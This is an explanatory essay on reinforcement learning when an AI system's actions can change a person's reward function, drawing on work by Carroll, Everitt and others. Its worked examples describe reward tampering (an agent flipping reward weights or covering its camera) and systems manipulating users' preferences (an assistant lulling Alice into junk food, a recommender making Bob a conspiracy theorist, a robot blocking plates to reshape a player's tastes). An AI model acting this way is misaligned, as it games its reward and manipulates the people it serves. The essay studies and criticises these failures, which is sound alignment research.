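# Reinforcement learning when interaction changes the reward function: why the usual objective is ill-defined, and what could replace it

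## Reward functions that depend on the person, and how interaction changes them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the system receives after each action. In a board game it might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the program cannot change what counts as a win. Many systems get their reward from people instead. A recommender system that picks videos may count clicks, and the developers of a chatbot may ask people which of two answers they like better. But people change their minds, sometimes because of the videos or answers they have seen. The reward function is then endogenous, meaning that the system's actions can change it. The standard theory assumes a fixed reward function, and it is far from clear what a system should maximise when that function can change.

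### The standard setting

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- a set S of states the world can be in;
- a set A of actions open to the system;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which attaches a number to that step.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the route that led there. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The horizon H is the number of steps over which rewards count, and the return is the sum of the rewards over those steps. Chance may affect what happens, so the system maximises the return it can expect on average:

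maximise over π: E_π[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The horizon can change which course of action is better. Suppose one course of action gives a reward of 3 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives 1 immediately and 2 at every later step. Over one step, the first has the higher total, 3 to 1. Over two steps they tie at 3, and over three steps the second has the higher total, 5 to 3.

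The R in the formula doesn't specify whose reward it is, or at what time. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that using an MDP means assuming the designer can assign rewards so that maximizing reward completes the task. This is easy for chess, but if the task is to serve a particular person well, the designer has to get the reward values from that person somehow.

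### Learning a reward function from people

Reward learning is the practice of estimating a reward function from what people do or say. The raw material can be clicks, ratings, comparisons between two outputs, demonstrations or spoken instructions. To turn choices into numbers, researchers generally assume that people are "Boltzmann-rational": they pick the better option more often, and the bigger the gap in reward, the more reliably they pick it. For a choice between A and B the formula is

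P(A chosen over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If options A and B have equal reward, people choose A 50 per cent of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 per cent. Reward learning infers the difference in reward from the choices, so if people choose A 73 per cent of the time, A's reward must be 1 higher than B's.

The formula treats every mistake as random noise, so it counts systematic mistakes as preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives several examples. Under the formula, a weak chess player seems to want to lose, someone who eats the doughnut they had sworn off seems to prefer doughnuts, and people who click on clickbait seem to like it.

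Carroll and colleagues define a person's current reward function as the evaluation of each possible step that the best available reward-learning technique would return if run on the person as they are today. They accept that this evaluation reflects mood, hunger, false beliefs and bias as well as preference. They call whatever inside the person affects the evaluation the cognitive state, written θ (theta), and each θ has its own reward function R_θ.

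One could object that this definition is too broad. A man who turns down breakfast because he has just had breakfast hasn't changed his values, and a woman who puts her umbrella back because the rain has stopped has only updated a belief. Carroll and colleagues more or less agree that such cases shouldn't count as changes of reward, but they include them because leaving them out would require separating these factors from preference in the data. They cite earlier results that learning people's biases is impossible in general.

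*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models the person's preferences and beliefs as separate variables, both hidden from the system and open to its influence. This separation is tidier, but if a system can raise its score by misinforming someone, the designer still has to make a value judgement that the score should reflect what the person would say with correct beliefs.

People's evaluations change quite a lot, according to the psychological and economic research that Kanwal and Tran survey. Hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they weigh risks. People plan to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one once it is close. Adolescents care more about novelty and their peers' approval, while older adults care more about close relationships. Even the way a question is asked has an effect. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival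 rate than when they hear the equivalent mortality rate.

Acting on a preference can also change it. After choosing between two things, people often rate the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. Later research found that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain, which suggests that a system can influence people's preferences most where they haven't yet made up their minds.

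The same survey's direct evidence about computer systems is thinner. In an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, altering what appeared in the news feed shifted the emotions people expressed in their own posts. In a randomised study before the 2018 US election, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These results make it hard to believe that a feed leaves θ unchanged, although neither is about what people want from the system itself.

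### Drift, tampering and changed people

A reward can change during use for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A person's reward function may drift for reasons unrelated to the system. For example, someone's taste in music changes between the ages of twenty and fifty whatever the recommender plays. Carroll and colleagues call a reward uninfluenceable when the person's reward function develops in the same way under every policy the system could follow. A designer still has to decide whether to prioritize the preferences of the twenty-year-old or the fifty-year-old, but the system can't gain anything by trying to change what the person wants.

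A system may instead corrupt the measurement of reward without changing what is being measured. Everitt and colleagues study this with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, where the designers want only diamonds. The reward the agent receives depends on two weights, one for diamonds and one for rocks, and the agent can flip each weight between −1 and +1 by standing on a particular tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both weights to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In another version, it leaves the weights alone and does the equivalent of taping pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. Everitt and colleagues can clearly call such behaviour tampering because they specify an intended reward function that never changes, so one can check the agent's behaviour against it.

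The problem is harder when the system changes what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, but her satisfaction is real rather than a faked reading, so the assistant has succeeded by the measure its developers chose. The Alice who made the request would have been horrified, and there is no fixed intended reward function, like the one in the grid world, for deciding which Alice is right.

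The line between tampering and changing a person is not always clear. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms affect users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They class this as tampering, assuming that the intended task is to serve useful content. That seems right if a like only measures usefulness. But if the goal is to serve what the user likes, the same behaviour has changed the goal itself, so the extra likes are not a measurement error.

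### The dynamic reward MDP

To study people like Alice, Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It is a tuple

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, {R_θ}⟩.

S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in under at least one policy. The transition function is now T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ), so each action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the state of the world. A family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ, replaces the single R.

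Each R_θ scores every possible step, including steps that take place while the person is in a cognitive state other than θ. This reflects the fact that people have views about what should happen to them at times when they will think differently. For example, a person can object today to being manipulated next year, even if they would be happy at the time. A single event can therefore have several scores, and the tuple doesn't specify which one to use.

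The tuple also isn't enough to tell whether a system has influenced someone, since θ could have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore take a baseline from the inaction policy, which always does nothing. "Nothing" is hard to define for a news feed, which has to show something. Three definitions use this baseline.

The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … that the inaction policy produces. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the reward.

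Under these definitions, preventing a change counts as influence, just as causing one does. If a player would have tired of a game within a month without its well-timed notifications, the notifications have influenced them. Any difference between the distributions counts, however small. The last definition requires *every* optimal policy to exert influence, so an objective doesn't meet it if even one optimal policy exerts none, although training might well produce another optimal policy that does.

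An objective can create an influence incentive even when the policy does nothing one would call trying to influence the person. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a policy only for being as random as possible. This objective doesn't depend on the person's reward function, but random actions may well push the person off their natural course. If they do, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the influence is purely a side effect.

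Other researchers use a narrower, causal notion. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and the posts and opinions together determine the clicks, which the system maximises. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) explain that the system has an "instrumental control incentive" over the opinions if choosing its effect on them, separately from everything else its decision affects, would make a difference to the clicks. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the opinions to the clicks.

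Suppose the designers instead reward the system for the clicks it would get from a user whose opinions had stayed as they were at the start. The user's actual opinions no longer affect the score, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. But the posts still change people's opinions, and if every best selection of posts does so, there is still an influence incentive as Carroll and colleagues define it. They chose this broader notion because they doubt that accidental influence is always mild, and they cite a simulated recommender system from earlier research where it was not. However, the term also covers much harmless and even welcome influence. A maths tutor whose best policies all leave the pupil fonder of algebra has an influence incentive too, so finding one doesn't settle whether anything is wrong.

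### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A small example from Carroll and colleagues lets us compare objectives numerically. Bob is in one of two cognitive states, "natural" or "influenced", and starts out natural. At each step the system either does nothing or shows him conspiracy content. The outside world has only one state, so only Bob's cognitive state can change.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
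|---|---|---|
| Score by natural Bob's reward function | 10 | −100 |
| Score by influenced Bob's reward function | −100 | 100 |
| Bob's state at the next step | natural | influenced |

The bottom row holds whichever state Bob is in now. One showing makes him a conspiracy theorist, and one step without any returns him to his previous state.

Both rows of scores apply at every step. Natural Bob gives −100 to showing the content to a Bob who already believes it, because he would not want it shown to him even then. Influenced Bob likewise gives −100 to not showing it to natural Bob.

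If Bob starts out natural, he stays natural under the inaction policy, and that is his natural reward evolution. If the system shows him the content at the first step, he is influenced at the second, so the policy has influenced the reward. If he starts out influenced, he recovers after one step under the inaction policy. Showing him the content at every step would prevent this recovery, so it would also influence the reward, even though his views would never change.

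Carroll and colleagues invented these numbers, choosing values that Bob might plausibly report if asked in each state, and they acknowledge that the example depends on them. With these values, no single policy is best under both reward functions, which they call normative ambiguity. Adding natural Bob's points to influenced Bob's would assume that a point is worth the same to both of them, and people disagree about whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense.

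## Why the usual objective has no definite meaning

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the system shows him conspiracy content at each of three steps. Natural Bob's reward function gives this a total of −300, and influenced Bob's gives it 300. One could also score each step by the reward function Bob holds when the step begins. The first showing then counts as −100 and the other two as 100 each, so the total is 100. The DR-MDP specifies every reward in these sums, but it doesn't specify which total is correct.

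This is what it means to call the usual objective ill-defined. For a person whose reward function can change, the formula becomes

maximise over π: E_π[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1,

and θ has no value. Until someone gives it one, the sum isn't a number and no policy maximises it. Two reward functions and three steps allow eight ways of filling it in, one choice per step, and for Bob these produce four different totals: −300, −100, 100 and 300. After the choice, what remains is an ordinary optimisation problem.

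The way developers collect their data always gives θ a value, so training never halts for lack of one. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes two ways this happens. Some methods fix a particular set of values or preferences as the target, while personalised assistants aim at whatever preferences they currently infer for the user. Either way, the developers have settled which self's preferences count, perhaps without noticing that they had a choice. Carroll and colleagues call the current approach to alignment "ill-posed" because it leaves such questions undetermined.

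### When the reward functions disagree

The missing θ does no harm if every value of it leads to the same policy. To separate the harmless cases from the others, Carroll and colleagues first define what is best by a single reward function. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it belongs to the set

argmax over π of E_π[ Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

which means that no other policy has a higher expected total when R_θ scores every step. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy belongs to this set for every θ in Θ.

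Bob's case meets the definition for any horizon, because showing the content loses 110 points each time by natural Bob's scores, and omitting it loses 200 points each time by influenced Bob's scores.

The ambiguity depends only on which action each Bob ranks higher. If we multiply or divide all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand, his best policy stays the same. So the ambiguity exists even if a point means something different to each Bob.

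A change in the reward function doesn't always make the best policy ambiguous. Suppose influenced Bob gave a reward of 5 to doing nothing and −20 to the content. His evaluations would still differ from natural Bob's, but never showing the content would be the best policy under both, so it would be natural to call it best for Bob.

However, under this definition a case is ambiguous if just one reachable cognitive state has different best policies from the others, even if only a very odd policy would lead to that state and the difference in reward is a fraction of a point. Most realistic cases will therefore count as ambiguous, including many where the stakes are trivial.

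To compare policies in an ambiguous case, the designer has to supply a trajectory objective, U. A trajectory, ξ (xi), is the full record of the states, the actions and the person's cognitive state at every step. U assigns one number to each trajectory, and a policy is optimal for U if it maximises the expected value of U(ξ). The three totals for Bob at the start of this section came from three different choices of U. A trajectory objective can even use reward functions that the person never held.

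Choosing U also determines which influence counts as good. If U uses natural Bob's scores throughout, making him a conspiracy theorist is a serious mistake, but if it uses influenced Bob's scores, the mistake is leaving him alone. This is true even if the designer has no opinion about conspiracy theories and only wanted a sensible way to add up rewards.

### Putting preferences into the state

A reinforcement learning researcher could reply that the problem comes from leaving the preferences, θ, out of the state. The state of an MDP can include anything that affects the reward, including things the system can change. For example, a household robot gets a high reward for serving breakfast to a hungry man and a low one for serving it to a man who has just eaten. The robot's actions change his hunger, but the objective is still well-defined. The researcher would treat preferences the same way,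 by making the state the pair (s, θ) and using one reward function that depends on the pair. The result is an ordinary MDP with an optimal policy that standard algorithms can find.

The difficulty appears when the designer has to write down this single reward function. Bob can be in two states and the system has two actions, so the designer needs four numbers. Here are three ways to fill them in from the scores we already have:

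| Bob's state and the system's action | Scored by Bob as he is at that step | Scored by natural Bob | Scored by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| natural, does nothing | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| natural, shows content | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| influenced, does nothing | −100 | 10 | −100 |
| influenced, shows content | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Best policy over three steps, starting natural | always show | never show | always show |

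Each column is one reward function on the combined state, and each gives an ordinary MDP. The first column leaves out natural Bob's objection to Bob receiving the content after he comes to believe it, and influenced Bob's objection to Bob being left alone before then. It probably looks like the obvious choice because it scores each state by the preferences Bob has in that state.

Carroll and colleagues therefore reply that a researcher who puts θ into the state to produce the first column has chosen real-time reward as the objective. This objective scores each step with the reward function held at that step, and it has serious problems of its own. If the researcher isn't trying to produce any particular column, U is still unspecified.

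They also notice that even the first reading is ambiguous. A person may start a step in one cognitive state and end it in another, so "the reward function held at that step" could mean the one held at the start or the one held at the end. When the system first shows Bob the content, he is natural at the start of the step and influenced at the end. Showing it scores −100 under the earlier reward function and 100 under the later one. With a horizon of one step, a system that uses the earlier reward function does nothing, and a system that uses the later one shows him the content.

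Hunger seemed unproblematic because the man's evaluations agree across his states. Whether the designer asks him when he is hungry or full, he will say that breakfast is good when he is hungry and pointless when he is full, so he would fill in the same table. Natural Bob and influenced Bob would fill in different tables. The objection is right about every case like hunger, and such cases probably include much of what reward learning would record as a change of reward, but it doesn't resolve Bob's case.

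One could defend the first column by arguing that whoever lives through a moment should be the one to judge it. That is a serious position, but the argument for it is ethical, and storing θ in the state does not strengthen that argument.

### Any trajectory objective gives an ordinary MDP

The objection is partly correct. A theorem in Carroll and colleagues' paper states that for any DR-MDP and any trajectory objective U, some ordinary MDP has exactly the same optimal policies.

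The proof constructs it. First, replace each state with the whole history up to that point:

(s₀, θ₀, a₀, s₁, θ₁, a₁, …, sₜ, θₜ).

The new transition function works like the old one, except that it appends each new action, state and cognitive state to the record. The reward is zero until the last step, when the system receives U(ξ) for the complete trajectory ξ. Each policy produces each trajectory with the same probability as before, so its expected total reward equals its expected value of U, and the same policies are optimal.

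With Bob and a horizon of two steps, there are four possible histories. The table gives the payment at the end for two choices of U.

| What the system does | Payment if the reward function Bob holds at the end judges both steps | Payment if natural Bob's judges both steps |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, then nothing | 20 | 20 |
| nothing, then content | 0 | −90 |
| content, then nothing | −90 | −90 |
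| content, then content | 200 | −200 |

Each column gives a valid MDP. In the first, the system should show Bob the content twice, and in the second it should never show it. The same construction works for any U, even one that rewards only conspiracy content on odd-numbered steps, so it gives no reason to prefer one U over another.

Once U is fixed, the theorem makes it possible to compute the best policy with the usual methods for MDPs. This can take a lot of memory, because with two actions there are more than a million possible histories after twenty steps. Some objectives need much less. If each step is scored by the reward function held at that step, the current θ is enough. If every step is scored by the final reward function, the system could keep a running total for each reward function and use the final one's total at the end. Carroll and colleagues leave open which objectives allow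 such savings in general.

### The reward hypothesis

The theorem resembles results from an older debate about what rewards can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, roughly that pursuing any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. If so, one might expect some reward function to capture the goal of serving Bob well.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) separate two questions that the reward hypothesis conflates, namely what the task is and how a designer who already has a task in mind can convey it to a learning system. They treat reward as an answer to the second question and study whether a Markov reward function, one that depends only on the latest step, can always convey the task. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a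 partial ranking of trajectories, and prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which the designer accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state. Suppose a reward function makes both acceptable policies optimal. Then each action is optimal in each state, so a policy that takes the same action in both is also optimal, even though the designer does not accept it. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists.

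Bob's problem is different. "Never show the content" and "always show the content" are both easy to express, and the two rows of scores in his original table express them. But his problem doesn't include an answer to the first question, whereas in this research the designer supplies one.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the general conditions. They start from a single preference relation, which ranks probability distributions over histories, and ask when some reward function matches it. Four of their five conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

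- Completeness: for any two options, the relation ranks one above the other or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third option never reverses their order.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

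A relation that meets these four conditions has a utility function u over histories. The designer can then set the reward for each step equal to the resulting increase in u, and the increases add up to the utility of the whole history. This resembles the reduction theorem with the reward spread over the steps, and it has the same drawback, because the reward may depend on everything that came before. The fifth condition removes that dependence. In its simplest form, it requires indifference about which of two equally likely histories gets an extra event added at the front.

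All five conditions apply to a single relation, but Bob has two, since natural Bob's ranking and influenced Bob's ranking each meet all five. Suppose the designer merges them by ranking one outcome above another only when both Bobs agree. Then neither "always show" nor "never show" ranks above the other, and they aren't equal either, so completeness fails. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that completeness excludes goals whose parts have no common measure, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. To get a complete ranking for Bob, the designer has to adopt one Bob's ranking or trade one's points against the other's, and both amount to choosing U.

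Bowling and colleagues cover the case where the preferences belong to a designer rather than to the learning system. Their results can therefore be applied once the designer has a complete ranking of what may happen to Bob, but they don't help the designer choose that ranking.

Their independence condition also limits what trajectory objectives can express. Suppose a designer wants the highest expected score subject to at most a 50 per cent chance of changing the person. Option X certainly changes the person and scores 10, while option Y certainly doesn't and scores 3. The rule forbids X, so Y is better. Now suppose the chosen option is applied only if a coin lands heads, and tails brings no change and no score. The gamble with X has a 50 per cent chance of change, which the rule allows, and an expected score of 5. The gamble with Y has an expected score of 1.5, so X is now better. No U can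 reproduce this reversal, because expected values always satisfy independence. Bowling and colleagues show the same for constrained MDPs, in which the system maximises one reward subject to limits on others. A designer who wants rules of this kind, such as a ban on altering the natural course of someone's preferences, has to impose them on the policy as a whole.

### Diana and the personal trainer

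Carroll and colleagues use a second example to argue that the structure of a DR-MDP doesn't always determine which reward function U should prioritise. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana assigns a reward of 10 to the trainer doing nothing and −100 to a nudge. When energised, she assigns −100 to the trainer doing nothing and 100 to a nudge, and she wants to be nudged even when she will be tired and won't welcome it.

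These numbers are the same as Bob's, so the two DR-MDPs are identical once we replace "natural" with "tired", "influenced" with "energised" and "show content" with "nudge". Under any rule that depends only on the mathematical structure, the system must therefore either nudge Diana and show Bob conspiracy theories, or leave both of them alone. Many people would rather nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right, no such rule gives the correct behaviour in both cases. The unidentifiability argument is that even if there is a correct answer, the formal description may not be enough to find it.

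Some readers will disagree with the judgement about Diana. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left on the couch, and Carroll and colleagues raise the worry about paternalism themselves. They rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess, and they assume that nudging is right only for the sake of argument.

But the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and opposite verdicts, and we can find a pair whose verdicts are less open to dispute. Suppose a delirious patient refuses a medicine. One dose makes him lucid, and one missed dose brings the delirium back. When lucid, he wants every dose, including those he will refuse when delirious. The numbers can again be the same, but few people would side with the delirious patient as readily as with natural Bob.

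Carroll and colleagues overstate the scope of their argument in one place. They imagine a single DR-MDP that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's, and claim that any U will go wrong in one of the two. But by their own definition, U can be any function of the trajectory, and the trajectory records which cognitive states occurred. A designer could therefore write a U that uses natural Bob's scores when Bob appears and energised Diana's when Diana does. Carroll and colleagues accept elsewhere that such tailored objectives are easy to write for simple examples. Their argument rules out rules that ignore what the states stand for, like "use the first reward function" or "use the current one". It doesn't rule out a rule that specifies the right self for each case, but for a social media feed or a general assistant, someone would have to do this for an enormous number of situations.

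A more basic reply is that the two cases look identical only because the description omits whether the content is false, whether Diana hired the trainer to push her, and whether either of them could have said no. If the state includes these facts, the two cases have different structures, and U can treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument depends partly on an incomplete description. They answer that in practice no one will manage to include everything relevant and get people to score it correctly, so a system may well learn nearly identical numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment.

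The reply is right that better descriptions help, and research on moral judgements suggests what they should include. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI should follow when people's moral choices shift over time. If the later choices reflect well-formed preferences, the AI should follow them. If people have stopped deliberating over all the information, there is a case for ignoring the shift. The recorded answers could be the same in both situations, so the designer needs to know what caused the change. But knowing the cause doesn't determine how much it should matter. If a DR-MDP recorded that the system deceived Bob, the designer would still have to specify in U how much the deception matters, and whether it matters if Bob is now glad of it.

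### One true reward function

Another response is to accept all of this but argue that each person, including Bob, has one true reward function, and that the changes we observe come from bias, mood or false belief. The missing θ would then have a correct value, and the objective would be well defined even if we didn't know that value.

Kanwal and Tran take a similar position. They write R*(τ) for a person's true experienced well-being over a whole trajectory τ, in which they include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. They accept that nobody can observe R* directly, and they add limits on how a system may change people while it pursues an imperfect estimate of R*. But R* is itself a trajectory objective, because it scores whole trajectories. Claiming that R* exists therefore means claiming that one U is correct, without specifying how it ranks a contented conspiracy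 theorist against an untroubled natural Bob.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. They also argue that even if it does, there are only two ways to find it, and neither is available. One is to infer it from people's flawed feedback, which requires an accurate model of how the flaws arise. The usual Boltzmann model is clearly wrong, and no one has a method that reliably improves on it at scale. The other is to put people in a condition where their feedback has no flaws, but no real person reaches the conditions philosophers have described, such as being fully informed and impartial.

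*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) bears on the first route. Reward functions often mix ends, which people want for their own sake, with means, which people want only because they believe they lead to those ends. In the paper's simple example, even slightly confusing the two makes a system that maximises the resulting reward perform very badly when judged by the person's real goals. This partly supports the view that people have a true reward function, since a person's learned reward function can change with their beliefs about means while their ends stay fixed. It also shows that a small error in recovering those ends can do a lot of damage.

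None of this proves that there is no true reward function. Someone who thinks there is one, but doesn't know which, can give each candidate a probability. Suppose the designer thinks that natural Bob's scores are the true ones with probability p, and influenced Bob's with probability 1 − p. Doing nothing then has an expected score of 10p − 100(1 − p) per step, and showing the content has −100p + 100(1 − p), so doing nothing is better if p is above about 65 per cent. Multiplying influenced Bob's scores by ten doesn't change his preferences, but it raises the threshold to about 95 per cent. The designer therefore still has to decide how to scale the two Bobs' scores relative to each other, and their rankings of the actions don't determine this.

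## Judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment

Suppose a woman takes up the violin at forty. At thirty she thought music was a waste of time, and at fifty she may think so again, but today she enjoys practising. It would be odd to count today's practice as a loss because of what she thought at thirty or may think at fifty. Her present self is spending the hour, so her present view seems to be the one that matters.

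Real-time reward, taken here to use the reward function held when each step begins, turns this thought into a trajectory objective:

U_RT(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

This approach has several advantages. Nobody has to decide which of a person's selves is the authentic one, because each self judges only its own time. When people change their minds, the system adapts, so someone who becomes a vegetarian gets vegetarian recipes from that day on. The ratings are also fairly easy to collect, because the system only needs to know what people think of things as they happen and never has to ask natural Bob about a life he hasn't led.

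### Why recommenders come close to it

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning usually gets its reward from engagement, such as clicks. Users click according to their preferences at that moment, so a click at step t is evidence about their reward function at step t. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a system maximises something close to real-time reward, even if its developers never considered whose preferences to use. They think this is true whether the system learns from logs of past behaviour or from simulated users built from those logs. It would also be true of a chatbot trained to maximise thumbs-up over a whole conversation, if the user rated each reply as it came.

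The match depends on some idealisations. The system must be able to infer the user's cognitive state from observations such as their viewing history, users in the same state must change in the same way, and the training data must cover the states the system will meet later. When these conditions fail, the learned reward blends the evaluations of many people in many moods, and it is hard to say whose view the system is serving. The user's future frame of mind still affects how much reward the system collects later, and this causes the problem.

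### Bob under real-time reward

If the system never shows Bob conspiracy content, he stays natural and every step scores 10, for a total of 10H. If it always shows him the content, the first step scores −100 and the other H − 1 steps score 100 each, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Horizon H | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

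No mixture of the two does better. Each step of delay before the first showing loses 90 points, and each step that influenced Bob goes without content loses at least 200. So for horizons of three steps or more, the best policy makes Bob a conspiracy theorist immediately and keeps him one.

Even if influenced Bob scored each showing at 11 instead of 100, influencing him would yield a higher total reward, but only over horizons of at least 112 steps.

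Carroll and colleagues also describe a milder case based on *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. Each dish needs three onions and one plate, and adds 25 points to the score. The player also gets a point of enjoyment for each task they do of a kind they like, and they come to like whatever they have been doing. A player who only likes handling plates can therefore get 26 points from a dish, while one who only likes handling onions can get 28. Under real-time reward, a robot teammate has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and starts on the onions. This does little harm, but the robot has still changed what the player enjoys so that each dish gives them more enjoyment.

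### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that covers many cases like Bob's. It applies to finite, deterministic problems with two cognitive states, an original and a changed one. The person moves to the changed state only if the system takes a particular action in a particular state of the world, and they never move back. Bob's case does not meet the last condition, because he recovers if the system leaves him alone, but making his change permanent would not change either total in the table.

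The theorem uses the long-run average of real-time reward:

r̄ = lim (1/h) × (total real-time reward over the first h steps), as h grows without limit.

Suppose some policy achieves a higher long-run average reward after the change than any policy can achieve without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward causes the change.

To prove this, Carroll and colleagues construct a policy that goes as quickly as possible to the state where it can cause the change, causes it, and then follows the policy with the higher average. The steps up to the change may go very badly, but the loss is fixed, so its effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The policy's long-run average therefore equals its average after the change. If that average is ahead by more than some positive amount ε per step, the total is ahead by more than εh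 once the horizon h is long enough, despite the early loss. Because the problem is finite, a single horizon is long enough for this policy to beat every policy that leaves the person unchanged. In Bob's case, the lead is 90 points per step and the fixed loss is 200, so the total lead is 90H − 200.

The condition doesn't include what either self wants. The original self may regard the change as a catastrophe, but its scores count for only k steps. Real-time reward therefore favours the influence, good or bad, if the later self gives high enough scores and the system looks far enough ahead.

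### An influence that both selves reject

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the person's two selves agree, because one could defend the result for Bob by saying that his selves disagree and one of them has to lose. In the new case, the system can do nothing, which leaves the person in their original state or returns them to it, or influence them, which puts them in the changed state at the next step.

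| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the original self | 5 | 0 |
| Score by the changed self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves score doing nothing 5 points higher than influencing the person at every step, so the case isn't normatively ambiguous. Never influencing the person is best by both reward functions. But influencing the person lowers the current step's real-time reward by 5 points and raises the next step's by 20, because the changed self scores everything higher. Maximizing real-time reward therefore means influencing the person at every step except the last, when there is no next step's reward to raise.

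With a horizon of three and a person who starts in the original state, the totals are:

| | Never influence | Influence twice, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All steps scored by the original self | 15 | 5 |
| All steps scored by the changed self | 75 | 65 |
| Real-time reward | 15 | 45 |

The case for real-time reward was that the person living through a moment should judge it. Here, the person would prefer at both the first and second steps that the system do nothing, but the system influences them anyway. The objective is based on the person's scores at each step, yet it leads the system to act against the preferences those scores express.

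Some cases support the other side. Suppose a man with depression finds nothing very enjoyable and dislikes his therapy sessions. The sessions help, and afterwards he enjoys everything more, though he still dislikes the sessions. His numbers could be exactly those in the table, and many people would want him to go. Carroll and colleagues consider whether a system should shift someone towards higher reward in such a case. They decide against it because they think the person's own reward functions should already reflect a judgement about whether the change is worth having.

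The disagreement depends on what the scores measure. If they only measure how unpleasant the session is, the man has given no opinion about being changed, and the defender of real-time reward has a good case for the therapy. But in this example influence always changes him, so each self could have included its view of the change in its score. If both selves did so and still prefer to be left alone, overruling them is much harder to justify.

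### Putting two selves on one scale

The result also depends on comparing one self's points with another's. Suppose we subtract 20 from both of the changed self's scores, so it gives doing nothing a 5 and influence a 0. Its preference stays the same, but influence now loses 5 points and gains nothing later, so it is never optimal under real-time reward.

We can't use the usual data to determine which version is right, because choices reveal only differences in reward. Under the Boltzmann formula, someone whose scores are 25 and 20 makes the same choices, with the same frequency of mistakes, as someone whose scores are 5 and 0. A developer therefore can't detect the extra 20 points by collecting more comparisons from the changed self.

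The unit of reward is also a problem, because changing it can change which policy is best. If we divide influenced Bob's scores by ten, he gives 10 to being shown the content and −10 to being left without it. Always showing it then earns 10H − 110, which is less than 10H at every horizon, so the policy that maximizes real-time reward leaves natural Bob alone. The Boltzmann formula fixes the unit, but it bases it on how consistently people choose. A person who reliably picks one video over another gets a bigger difference in reward than a person who wavers, even if neither cares much about videos.

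A recommender that counts clicks avoids the calculation by giving every click the same value. This is also a choice of scale, and a rather strange one, because an idle click counts as much as a click on something the user badly wanted to see. A designer could instead give each self a weight, but would have to justify the weights.

Adding up the steps also assumes that how well a life goes is the sum of how well its moments go, which philosophers such as Derek Parfit and James Griffin have questioned. The order of the steps doesn't affect the sum, so a life whose steps score 0, 50 and 100 has the same total as one whose steps score 100, 50 and 0, though most people would prefer the first. Carroll and colleagues accept addition for the objectives they compare, but they don't take a position on whether different selves share a scale.

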